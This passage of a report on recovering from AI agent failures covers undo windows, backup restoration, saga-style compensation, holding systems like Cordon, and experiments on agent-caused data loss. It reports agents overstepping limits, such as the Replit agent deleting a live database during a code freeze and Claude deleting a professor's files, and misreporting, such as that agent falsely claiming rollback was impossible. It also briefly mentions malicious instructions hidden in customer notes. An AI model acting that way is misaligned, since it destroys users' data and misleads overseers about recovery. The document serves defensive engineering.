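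An automatic response also fails if its sensor measures the wrong thing. Google Cloud (2026) reports such a case, again without an AI agent, in an outage at a UK data centre on 20 October 2026. The building had two power lines, and staff had disconnected one for repairs. When a cable fault cut the other, the controller should have started the generators. But its sensor was on the outer side of the open switch and still measured voltage on the disconnected line, so the controller treated the building as having power. A standby controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way. Staff tried to transfer the building to another supply through the controller, but the same reading caused it to block the transfer. The batteries ran out before staff could complete the transfer by other means.

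Monitoring alerted Google's engineers four minutes after the computers lost power, but the disruption lasted more than six hours. Other automatic responses made the disruption worse. Work moved to neighbouring sites so suddenly that it used up their spare capacity, and some databases took up to 95 minutes to switch over because the notification came late.

The web shop's cut-off could have a similar blind spot if it counted the orders on staging while an agent deleted those in production. The staff can find such mistakes by trying to trigger the cut-off on purpose, for example by removing a marked test order from production. They should also be able to stop the agent by hand without relying on the cut-off.

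### Automated responders

An agent can also notice the failure. An automated responder can read every log entry at any hour, compare an alert with the latest changes and wake the right person. It might have taken only minutes to deal with the OpenAI email that sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. It would have helped less in the June 2025 outage. Finding the cause in one minute instead of ten would have let Google finish the stop after 31 minutes instead of 40, if everything else had taken as long.

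Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for this kind of help. Of the 185 sources in their survey, 28 evaluate language models directly on operational work, and 13 of these describe working systems. One of the 13 systems only retrieves and summarises information, and seven diagnose faults without changing anything. Six of these eight are connected to real production work. One system, MonitorAssistant, helps engineers configure monitoring and interpret alarms at a cloud service. These results support the claim that an agent can shorten the time between an alert and an explanation, but a firm would have to measure the time saved on its own incidents.

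There is much less evidence for responders that act. Five of the 13 systems can propose changes or make limited ones, and researchers evaluated four of those five in test settings. None of the 13 demonstrates the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal, and none has an independently assessed reversal mechanism. The sample is also small, and companies don't publish everything they use. Five researchers selected and classified the survey's sources without a second, independent coding, so another team might make some of those choices differently.

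Diagnosis can go wrong too. Bilal and colleagues warn of coherent explanations that have little connection to the system under investigation, and of outdated instructions for staff. A responder that blames the wrong change could lead an employee to reverse a good one while the original fault continues.

For now, the web shop has good reason to let a responder read the logs, raise alerts and suggest causes. It could also let the responder pause the working agent and its queues, because a mistaken pause does little harm and an employee can end it. Changes to the shop itself should wait for a person. The responder should have its own credential and source of readings, since a second agent that relies on the first one's readings may repeat its mistake, as Google's standby controller did.

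## Restoring what was changed

After staff stop an agent, they still have to repair what it did. How much they can repair depends on the kind of action, what somebody saved beforehand and how soon they noticed the mistake.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

An action is reversible if the system can return exactly to its earlier state. It is compensable if a second action can offset the effect but not remove it. It is final if neither is possible.

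| Kind of action | Web shop example | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing the delivery charge on staging from 5.90 to 4.90 | Nothing, once someone sets it back |
| Compensable | Booking a courier collection that nobody needs | A cancellation fee |
| Final | Deleting the only copy of the orders | The orders are still lost |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact reversal: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or agent doing the repair has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The wrong charge on staging meets all three. The same edit on the live shop fails the third because customers have paid 4.90. Staff can correct the charge but can only compensate for those sales.

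An action's name is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can reverse it. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Withdrawn messages are hard to classify because the recipient may have read them or passed them on before they disappeared from the inbox. Waghmare and Sufi classify any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The right label depends on the content. A correction repairs nearly all the harm if an agent tells 40 customers that their parcels will arrive on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sends one customer's address to the other 39. A program that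 has to choose a label before sending may not be able to tell these cases apart, so "irreversible" is the safer label, though it means more requests for approval.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that can change something, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. Each label describes the broadest effect a tool can have, so a narrower use of the same tool may be easier to undo. The labels are also drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched them. In 67 of the other 73, he judged the action harder to undo than the draft label indicated. The 57% is therefore a rough figure, and it describes the available tools rather than how often agents use them.

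A better model can't make an irreversible action reversible. Zhai and colleagues point out that no amount of planning can unsend an email that has arrived, so the remedy is to change the tools. For example, a mail program can hold each message for a while before sending it.

### Undo windows

Such a delay creates an undo window, the period after an action during which the system can still reverse it. The window helps only if

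detection time + time needed to reverse the action < undo window

If the web shop's mail program holds messages for eight minutes and the staff don't notice a mistake for 30 minutes, the messages will already have been out for 22 minutes. With a 48-hour window, like the one Railway now gives deleted volumes, the staff would still have more than 47 hours to undo the mistake. But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the window has closed.

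Detection times vary, so an average can be misleading. The table shows the chance that staff notice a failure before the window closes, assuming they are equally likely to notice it in any minute.

| Average detection time | 8-minute window | 48-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 day | Under 1% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | Under 1% | 6% | 63% |

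If detection times are exponentially distributed, the probability of detecting a failure while it can still be reversed is 1 − e^(−w/m), where w is the length of the recovery window and m is the average detection time. Extending the window from two days to 30 helps little with a deleted database, which staff notice quickly. It helps much more with failures that take longer to notice, such as missing records that nobody opens until the end of the month.

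Some undo windows depend on the number of changes rather than on time. If a program keeps the last 20 versions of a file, an employee who edits it twice a day can go back ten days, but an agent that edits it every six seconds can go back only two minutes.

A single mistake can destroy both files and the copies needed to restore them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who had Claude Code rebuild a test folder. The folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, the program that kept the project's earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since been deleted.

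William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent reported the deletion and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. He was able to restore them because Dropbox still had copies.

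### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent wrongly reported that a deletion could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the agent on Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. On about the ninth day of the project, it still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

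When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database. Lemkin tried the feature anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believed it might have spent days re-entering records or let the undo window close. An agent's untested claim about a rollback feature is weak evidence, like its other reports. The list of backups and the hosting company's support staff are better sources, but the list can be incomplete. At PocketOS, the backups looked lost to the customer, but Railway still had a copy. The customer's staff should keep looking until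 the host confirms that no copy exists.

### The lost television edit

In another case, a backup system was in place but failed. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality television series. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server shortly before the files disappeared.

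The agent's role is disputed. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* says that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown in which files were deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human factors and a failed backup system but didn't entirely rule out AI. Giving an agent too much access could count as a human factor, so these statements don't establish what deleted the files.

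The failed backup is less disputed. The raw footage survived, so the series can be edited again, but Aftonbladet reported that several hundred days of work were lost. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. None of the three reports explains why the backup failed. A firm can find many such faults in advance by periodically restoring a backup and opening the files.

### Recovery step by step

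The sequence of recovery steps matters because a hasty repair can destroy data that survived the mistake. Suppose the web shop's agent deletes 300 old orders at 10 a.m. to make its test easier to read, and an employee notices at 2 p.m. The last backup is from 2 a.m., and restoring the whole database from it would erase the 85 new orders that have arrived since the backup.

Before anyone attempts a repair, the staff preserve the evidence by copying the agent's record of tool calls, the database's audit log and the damaged database itself, which is the only place that has the 85 new orders. They also pause any job that deletes old backups, so that those backups remain available for a restore. They don't let the agent attempt the repair.

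Next, they establish the last good state, the one just before the first harmful action. This may be earlier than the first sign of trouble. If the audit log shows that the agent also removed some customer accounts at 9:40, a copy from 9:50 is already damaged. Going back further than necessary, however, discards good work. Zhai and colleagues tested a similar rule for users who change their request while an agent is working. The agent goes back only to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again and discarded far less finished work.

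The staff then restore the backup as a separate database. Loading it over the live database would erase the 85 new orders, and if the backup turned out to be faulty, the shop would have neither version. A separate copy also lets them compare the backup with the live database. The copy should have no connection to the mail program or the payment service. Otherwise, shop software running on it might resend every message that was waiting at 2 a.m.

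The fourth step is to reconcile the restored data with legitimate changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files in which an agent edited one paragraph and a colleague later edited another. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

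Two of their other tests show how misleading a successful undo can be. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

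In the web shop, the staff should copy the 300 missing orders from the restored database into the live one and leave the 85 new orders alone. They should also look for duplicates, since a customer whose order had vanished may have placed it again.

The last step is to check permissions as well as data. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of undoing five failed agent jobs, with 15 trials for each method. Two common Git commands typically left 73 differences in the files, and work couldn't continue correctly after any of the trials. Adding a clean-up command made 12 of the 15 trials succeed. The combination failed on the job in which the agent had changed a file's permissions, which ordinary Git commands didn't restore.

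Restoring a backup can also bring back old permissions. If staff revoke the agent's password at 2:05 p.m. and then restore everything from a 2 a.m. backup that includes the list of accounts, the password becomes valid again.

### Sagas

A database can apply a group of changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but it can't do the same for an email or a courier booking. This method is also impractical for long jobs, because the database may have to lock other users out of the records until the job ends.

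In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into steps, each of which takes effect on its own and has a compensating step. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ the compensating steps, the system aims for one of two outcomes:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the job fails after step j

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The compensating steps run in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Other people can see a saga's steps before they are undone, so another traveller may find the hotel full because of a booking that is cancelled a minute later.

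Sagas suit jobs whose steps a developer knows in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and Perera and colleagues argue that a developer can't write recovery code for every path it might take. A five-step job with ten tools has 100,000 possible sequences. The developer can instead prepare one compensating action for each tool, but the system still has to work out the right order to run them in during the job and find the details they need, such as the booking number.

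This approach works poorly for coding agents, because one of their main tools runs any command the model requests. "Cancel flight" always compensates for "book flight", but the repair for "run a command" depends on the command and on what was there before it ran.

### Systems that undo an agent's actions

RAC adds saga-style recovery to existing agent programs. It records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and gives the agent a summary. It gets each action's compensating action from the developer or the tools' descriptions, and otherwise asks a language model to find it.

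Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They compared it with an ordinary agent, an agent whose instructions explained how to recover, and SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole job and its compensating steps in advance. Each system attempted each task three times.

| Failure | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
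|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

These results favour RAC, but they are preliminary. The researchers designed the three tasks themselves and had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. When they repeated the flight-booking task with a more capable model, GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every time. On a larger set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM performed about equally well. Both succeeded in 97% of airline cases, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent, although handing a case to a person could count as success.

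RAC assumes a tool is harmless if it finds no compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues justify this with the example of a print command, which nobody can undo and which shouldn't stop the recovery. But the most dangerous actions have no compensating action either, so RAC would treat permanently deleting a volume the same way as printing a page.

Recovery also has to be triggered by an error. The PocketOS agent's request to delete the production volume succeeded, so a system that waits for failed calls would not have started recovery. Developers can add instructions for detecting mistakes in calls that succeed, but somebody has to anticipate the mistake.

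STRATUS, a system of agents for repairing cloud services, uses a rule called "transactional no-regression": the agents undo a repair if it makes the service worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, compares the rule to a rollback mechanism. The review finds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from test systems and collections of code. The rule works only if repairs can be undone and there is a reliable measure of whether the service has got worse.

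### Holding actions back

Cordon postpones changes so that there is less to undo. The agent edits a temporary copy of the files and sees its own changes there, while the real files stay unchanged. Emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the job, Cordon checks the changes and the waiting actions together, then either applies the changes and releases the approved actions or discards everything.

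Chen and colleagues gave an agent 45 jobs designed to include a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers built the jobs around five types of risk that Cordon is designed to detect, so the result shows that Cordon works on those types but doesn't show how often it would stop an unfamiliar mistake. Some of the jobs concerned leaked passwords rather than damage.

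In all 15 undo trials described earlier, Cordon restored the files exactly and work could continue. The undo typically took about four milliseconds, because Cordon only had to discard the temporary copy. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

These guarantees cover only actions that pass through Cordon. If an agent uses an unsupported add-on to change a remote database, Cordon can refuse or record the action but can't undo it. Holding actions back is also awkward when the next step needs a real reply. For example, an agent that has to print a courier's tracking number on a label can't finish while the booking is still in the outbox. A wrong action that passes the final check still takes effect.

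Few researchers have built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, classified 435 works related to agents that keep memories or other stored information between jobs. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory, systems that compensate for a half-finished job, and systems that undo an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe the last kind is rarer still. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses and what it costs. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it contains little about the undo features of commercial products.

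### Repeated effects after a restart

Many agent programs save their progress so that a long job can continue after a crash. Restarting from a saved point restores the agent's record of its work but doesn't undo its actions in other systems. Suppose the web shop's agent has to refund €12 to each of 40 customers. The program saves its progress before the first refund and crashes after the 25th. When it restarts, its record shows no refunds, so it starts again at the first customer and refunds 25 people twice, which costs the shop an extra €300.

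Saving after every refund reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the program can still crash between making a payment and recording it. A lost reply can also leave a completed payment unrecorded. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for how agents recover from faults, describes a payment service that completes a charge, but its reply never arrives and the agent sees only a timeout error. If the agent assumes the charge failed and retries, the customer may pay twice.

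The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program attaches to a request. If the payment service receives a second request with the same label, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. The label has to stay the same after a restart, so the web shop could build it from the order number and the word "refund". If the agent makes up a new label each time, the service will treat the repeat as a new payment. The service has to support such labels, and many older systems don't.

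Without them, the program needs its own lasting record of outside actions, separate from the progress it rewinds. Ding and colleagues describe a research system that keeps such a record of irreversible effects and checks it when an agent restarts. Cordon doesn't resend an action after a crash unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. If the outcome is unclear, it leaves the case for review. In the web shop, an employee would then check the payment service's list of refunds before letting the agent continue.

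## Deciding what to change after a failure

After restoring the data, a firm can change the agent, by choosing another model or rewriting the instructions, or it can change the system around the agent, such as its permissions and the backups. One view is that the firm should change the system first, because the damage from a mistake depends more on the system than on the agent.

### The argument for changing the system

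The best-known deletions seem to support this view. Instructions didn't prevent them. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze, PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands, and Grigorev had told his agent not to touch production. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* adds that in all three cases the data came back from a layer the agent couldn't reach. An experiment can test the last premise, that the same mistake has different results in different systems.

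The first premise is weaker than it seems, because when an instruction prevents a deletion, there is no incident to report. In a small test described earlier, agents overstepped much less often when the request stated what the user had authorised. The recoveries were also partly luck, since neither PocketOS nor Grigorev knew that the copy existed.

One objection to the conclusion is that a better agent might not have tried the deletion at all, and then the permissions and backups wouldn't have mattered. Another is that people overrule good advice, as Grigorev did when his agent suggested keeping the two websites separate, and a new safeguard won't help much if the same person can switch it off.

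Splitting the expected loss into three factors resolves part of the disagreement: the chance that the agent tries something harmful, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the loss that remains after recovery. The agent mostly affects the first factor, and the system mostly affects the other two. Because the factors multiply, reducing any one to zero prevents the loss, so "a better agent would have prevented this" and "a backup would have prevented this" can both be true. A firm needs to know how far it can reduce each factor and what that would cost.

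### Scripted mistakes on four databases

The first part of the November 2026 database experiment used a script instead of a model. The script made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or running a staging clean-up on production, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite databases. The researchers varied the permissions, ran each mistake with and without a backup, and then tried to recover the data with the database engine's own tools.

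Only 1 of the 21 mistakes that could be compared caused permanent loss on some engines but not on others, against a prediction of at least 30%. The script opened a transaction (a group of changes that can still be cancelled), deleted the orders table and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final. Without any preparation, then, almost the same mistakes caused permanent loss on all four engines, which counts against the third premise.

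The researchers also compared a restricted account, set up as each vendor advises, with a blocklist that refuses commands matching dangerous patterns. The table covers five of the nine kinds of mistake. Each case is one mistake on one database engine that would have caused permanent loss without either safeguard. The table omits SQLite because it has no user accounts.

| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by the restricted account | Stopped by the blocklist | Stopped by both together |
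|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting whole tables | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Running the staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these scores follow from the design. The restricted account can't change a table's structure, so it was bound to stop mistakes of that kind. The researchers wrote the blocklist and the mistakes in the same week, so the blocklist's perfect score on changed rows is weak evidence of how it would handle other people's mistakes.

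The last row is more informative. A staging clean-up uses ordinary deletions that the account must be able to make, and the commands look the same on either database. A safeguard would have to check which database it is connected to, and the experiment didn't test a safeguard that does this.

Backups worked even for that mistake. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and engine caused permanent loss of protected data, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but it doesn't show how much a busy shop would recover, because no new orders arrived between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the recovery, so staff have to check the list of accounts separately.

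### Live agents on nine databases

In the second part, models again chose the actions. Six small models, running on one laptop, worked on an invented shop in 9,468 trials across nine engines. The tasks included freeing disk space, cleaning up staging and counting cancelled orders during a code freeze, and the requests contained no warning of the hazards. Every fiftieth production record was marked as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent deleted or altered a marked record without good reason and the engine's own tools couldn't restore it. This part had no prepared backups.

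In the main comparison, four of the models each attempted 12 tasks in three wordings, three times per wording, which gives 432 trials per engine and account type. The shop's database also contained a backup copy of the orders table, so the table below shows separately how often agents lost original records.

| Engine | Permanent loss, standard account | Permanent loss, restricted account | Loss of original records, standard account | Loss of original records, restricted account |
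|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | about 6% | – |

Cassandra and ClickHouse provide the best evidence for the third premise. Before recovery, agents with the standard account lost protected records in 14.4% of trials on Cassandra and 15.7% on ClickHouse, much as on the other engines. But Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and every one of those losses could be undone. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes, and the researchers tested recovery within seconds, so a firm that is slower to notice a deletion may lose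 more. The researchers also added the recovery test for these two engines after seeing the first results, which makes it less convincing than a test planned in advance.

Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the standard account, 215 (55%) lost the backup copy but no original records. In 154 of these, the agent was following the user's instruction to remove everything except five named tables, and the copy wasn't one of them. Losing a backup matters if staff rely on it, but customers wouldn't notice, so the columns for original records better measure immediate harm.

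By that measure, the restricted account worked where it blocked the command that did the damage. It prevented nearly all the loss on Valkey and Kafka, where agents had mostly wiped or deleted whole collections. In 23 of Valkey's 57 loss trials, the agent tried to empty staging but emptied production, because in the researchers' set-up every new connection starts in the production database. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the restricted account barely changed the loss of original records, because agents could still delete or change rows. In the disk-space task, agents that weren't allowed to empty or delete a table deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A third to just over half of the losses on these four engines weren't accidents, because they came from a task with a malicious instruction hidden in a customer note.

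The models differed about as much as the engines. With the standard account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, and loss of original records from 1.5% to 8.1%. The differences among models and among engines are less certain than one would expect from 432 trials, because repeats of the same task nearly always ended the same way. Each engine therefore provides only about a dozen independent tests.

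Agents also failed to give a usable account of the damage in at least 149 (20%) of the 739 trials where damage occurred. In 123 of these, the agent stopped before writing a report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. Only 26 of the 616 written reports definitely missed or denied the damage, so a more truthful model would have fixed only a small share of these failures. A firm could fix more of them by having the program around the model list every change automatically.

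### Whether engines matter more than models

Before running the main trials, the researchers registered seven hypotheses and the rules for judging them. Three passed, two of them largely because of the design: the restricted account beat the blocklist on one kind of mistake, and backups restored the data. Four failed, the first being the prediction about different engines. The second was that more than 25% of damaging trials would end without an accurate report, and the evidence fell slightly short of that. The third, that agents follow hidden instructions equally often on every engine, had too few trials to settle it. The fourth was uninformative because the agents never encountered the situation it was about.

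The third hypothesis that passed was that attempts at damage would vary more between engines than between models. It is the most relevant to the argument over whether to change the agent or the system. Agents issued a destructive command in 36% to 62% of trials, depending on the engine, and in 50% to 56%, depending on the model. The spread between engines was 4.1 times as large as the spread between models.

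There are good reasons to doubt this ratio, and the researchers give most of them. The measure counted deletions the user had asked for and missed some kinds of update. When the researchers corrected for some of the missed updates and used only the hazardous tasks, the ratio fell to 1.9, with a margin of error that included 1, which would mean no difference. The comparison also had nine engines but only four models. The highest and lowest of nine values usually lie further apart than the highest and lowest of four, so the ratio would typically be about 1.5 even if engines and models mattered equally.

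The models also completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey. On the five engines that all four models could operate reasonably well, the ratio was 0.44, so the models varied more than the engines, although this result too is uncertain. For permanent loss on all nine engines, the ratio was 1.13, which is no clear difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the choice of engine matters more than the choice of model. It better supports the narrower claim that a firm can recover from many kinds of mistake if it has prepared backups, whatever made the mistake.

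The study is also limited by the models it tested. Most had 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and none were leading models or commercial agents. A stronger agent might make fewer or different mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to its risk. The findings on database recovery apply more readily to other agents, because how a database recovers from a given command doesn't depend on the model that issued it.

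The researchers also make a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and sell a related product. Before the experiment, they disclosed that one possible result would suit the way their tool restricts agents. They published the trial records, so others can check the counts, but left out a planned human check of the scoring because they hadn't documented it well enough.

### Larger models on hazardous tasks

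*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models of different sizes on 716 coding tasks. Each task gave the agent a project with files and a history in an isolated test environment. In 289 tasks, the project contained a malicious instruction, a type of failure not covered here. In 186, the request was harmless, but the agent could choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to make one small change. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a comment in a file, warned that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

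Fixed rules flagged dangerous commands and harmful changes to the project, and a language model could flag more violations but couldn't remove any. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, leaving out runs where the agent failed to do the task or refused unnecessarily.

| Model | All tasks | Dangerous shortcuts | Warnings in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 78.6% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
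| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 77.3% | 67.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 73.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (lowest overall) | 54.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (highest overall) | 84.7% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Making the Qwen model 44 times larger lowered the overall violation rate by only about five percentage points. The choice of model family mattered more, with a gap of 30 points between the best and the worst. A buyer therefore has little reason to expect a larger model of the same family to be much safer. More capable models can do more harm because they get further with the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or needlessly refused about half as often as the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate rose from 72.4% to 79.6%.

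These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because Hu and colleagues built a hazard into every task. They also counted an unsafe recommendation as a violation, even if the agent didn't act on it. Still, the best model took or recommended an unsafe step in more than half of the runs counted in the table, so choosing it wouldn't remove the need for permissions and backups.

### Replayed incidents

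*Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a more direct test of what causes a failure, called ROGUE-AI. AI systems from several companies rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations, and a program decided from the final state whether harm had occurred. Nearly all the simulations had a control version, which in most cases differed only in lacking the hazard that the report blamed. For the Replit deletion, the tests used the production database in the incident version and a temporary database in the control. The effect of the hazard is

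effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without the hazard)

Five current models attempted 108 replications of 96 incidents, three times in each version. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, an effect of about 18 percentage points. The 48 replications without an attacker gave similar results.

| Model | Harm with the hazard, no attacker | Harm in the controls |
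|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |

Across all 108 replications, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. This is the strongest evidence here for changing the system, but the percentages depend on the researchers' choice to test five fairly similar models in very different situations. Better models do seem to avoid some of these mistakes. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five had repeated, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five.

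The average result in the Replit replication hides such differences. The tested models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only one of their six combined sessions. When the same two models ran in the commercial agents Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing. In another replication, where the agent had copied placeholder files instead of the real ones, both products deleted the originals every time.

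The researchers also changed one thing at a time in replications where the models nearly always did harm. Repeating the rule in the user's message still left harm rates of 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in one of 40 sessions, though the rate for other models was as high as 62%. With a note of equal length about something else, the rate was 83% or more. Adding the hazard note is a change to the system, but its effect depends on the model, so a firm can't treat the two as entirely separate.

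Asking a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all harm in 135 sessions, though the simulated user, unlike the employees discussed earlier, never got tired. The confirmations also reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.6-luna finished from 40% to 26%.

Replications can differ from the original events. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and only 6 of its versions matched the first ones on whether the incident repeated. Twelve replications did not produce the reported harm with any model, mostly because the reports left out what the agent had seen before it acted.

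### The AWS interruption of December 2025

One of those twelve was a version of a deletion at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services, in one of two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises this account, which puts the interruption at 13 hours.

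Amazon denied that AI was the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or through a manual action. It added that no customer had asked about the interruption.

The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible, since both describe an agent working with access that was too broad. According to The Decoder, Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes.

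They disagree more about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. The Standard dates both outages to December, while TechTarget dates them to the previous few months. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but also said that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that there was a second incident. In March 2026, Fortune wrote that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone later removed the reference. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause, but none of these accounts establishes what happened in December.

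After a failure, it helps to ask what would have happened if one condition had been different. If the role had had narrower permissions, AWS would have refused the deletion. If a second person had needed to approve it, that person would probably have objected to deleting a live environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the explanation of user error, but peer review is also a sensible remedy for broad permissions, whoever uses them.

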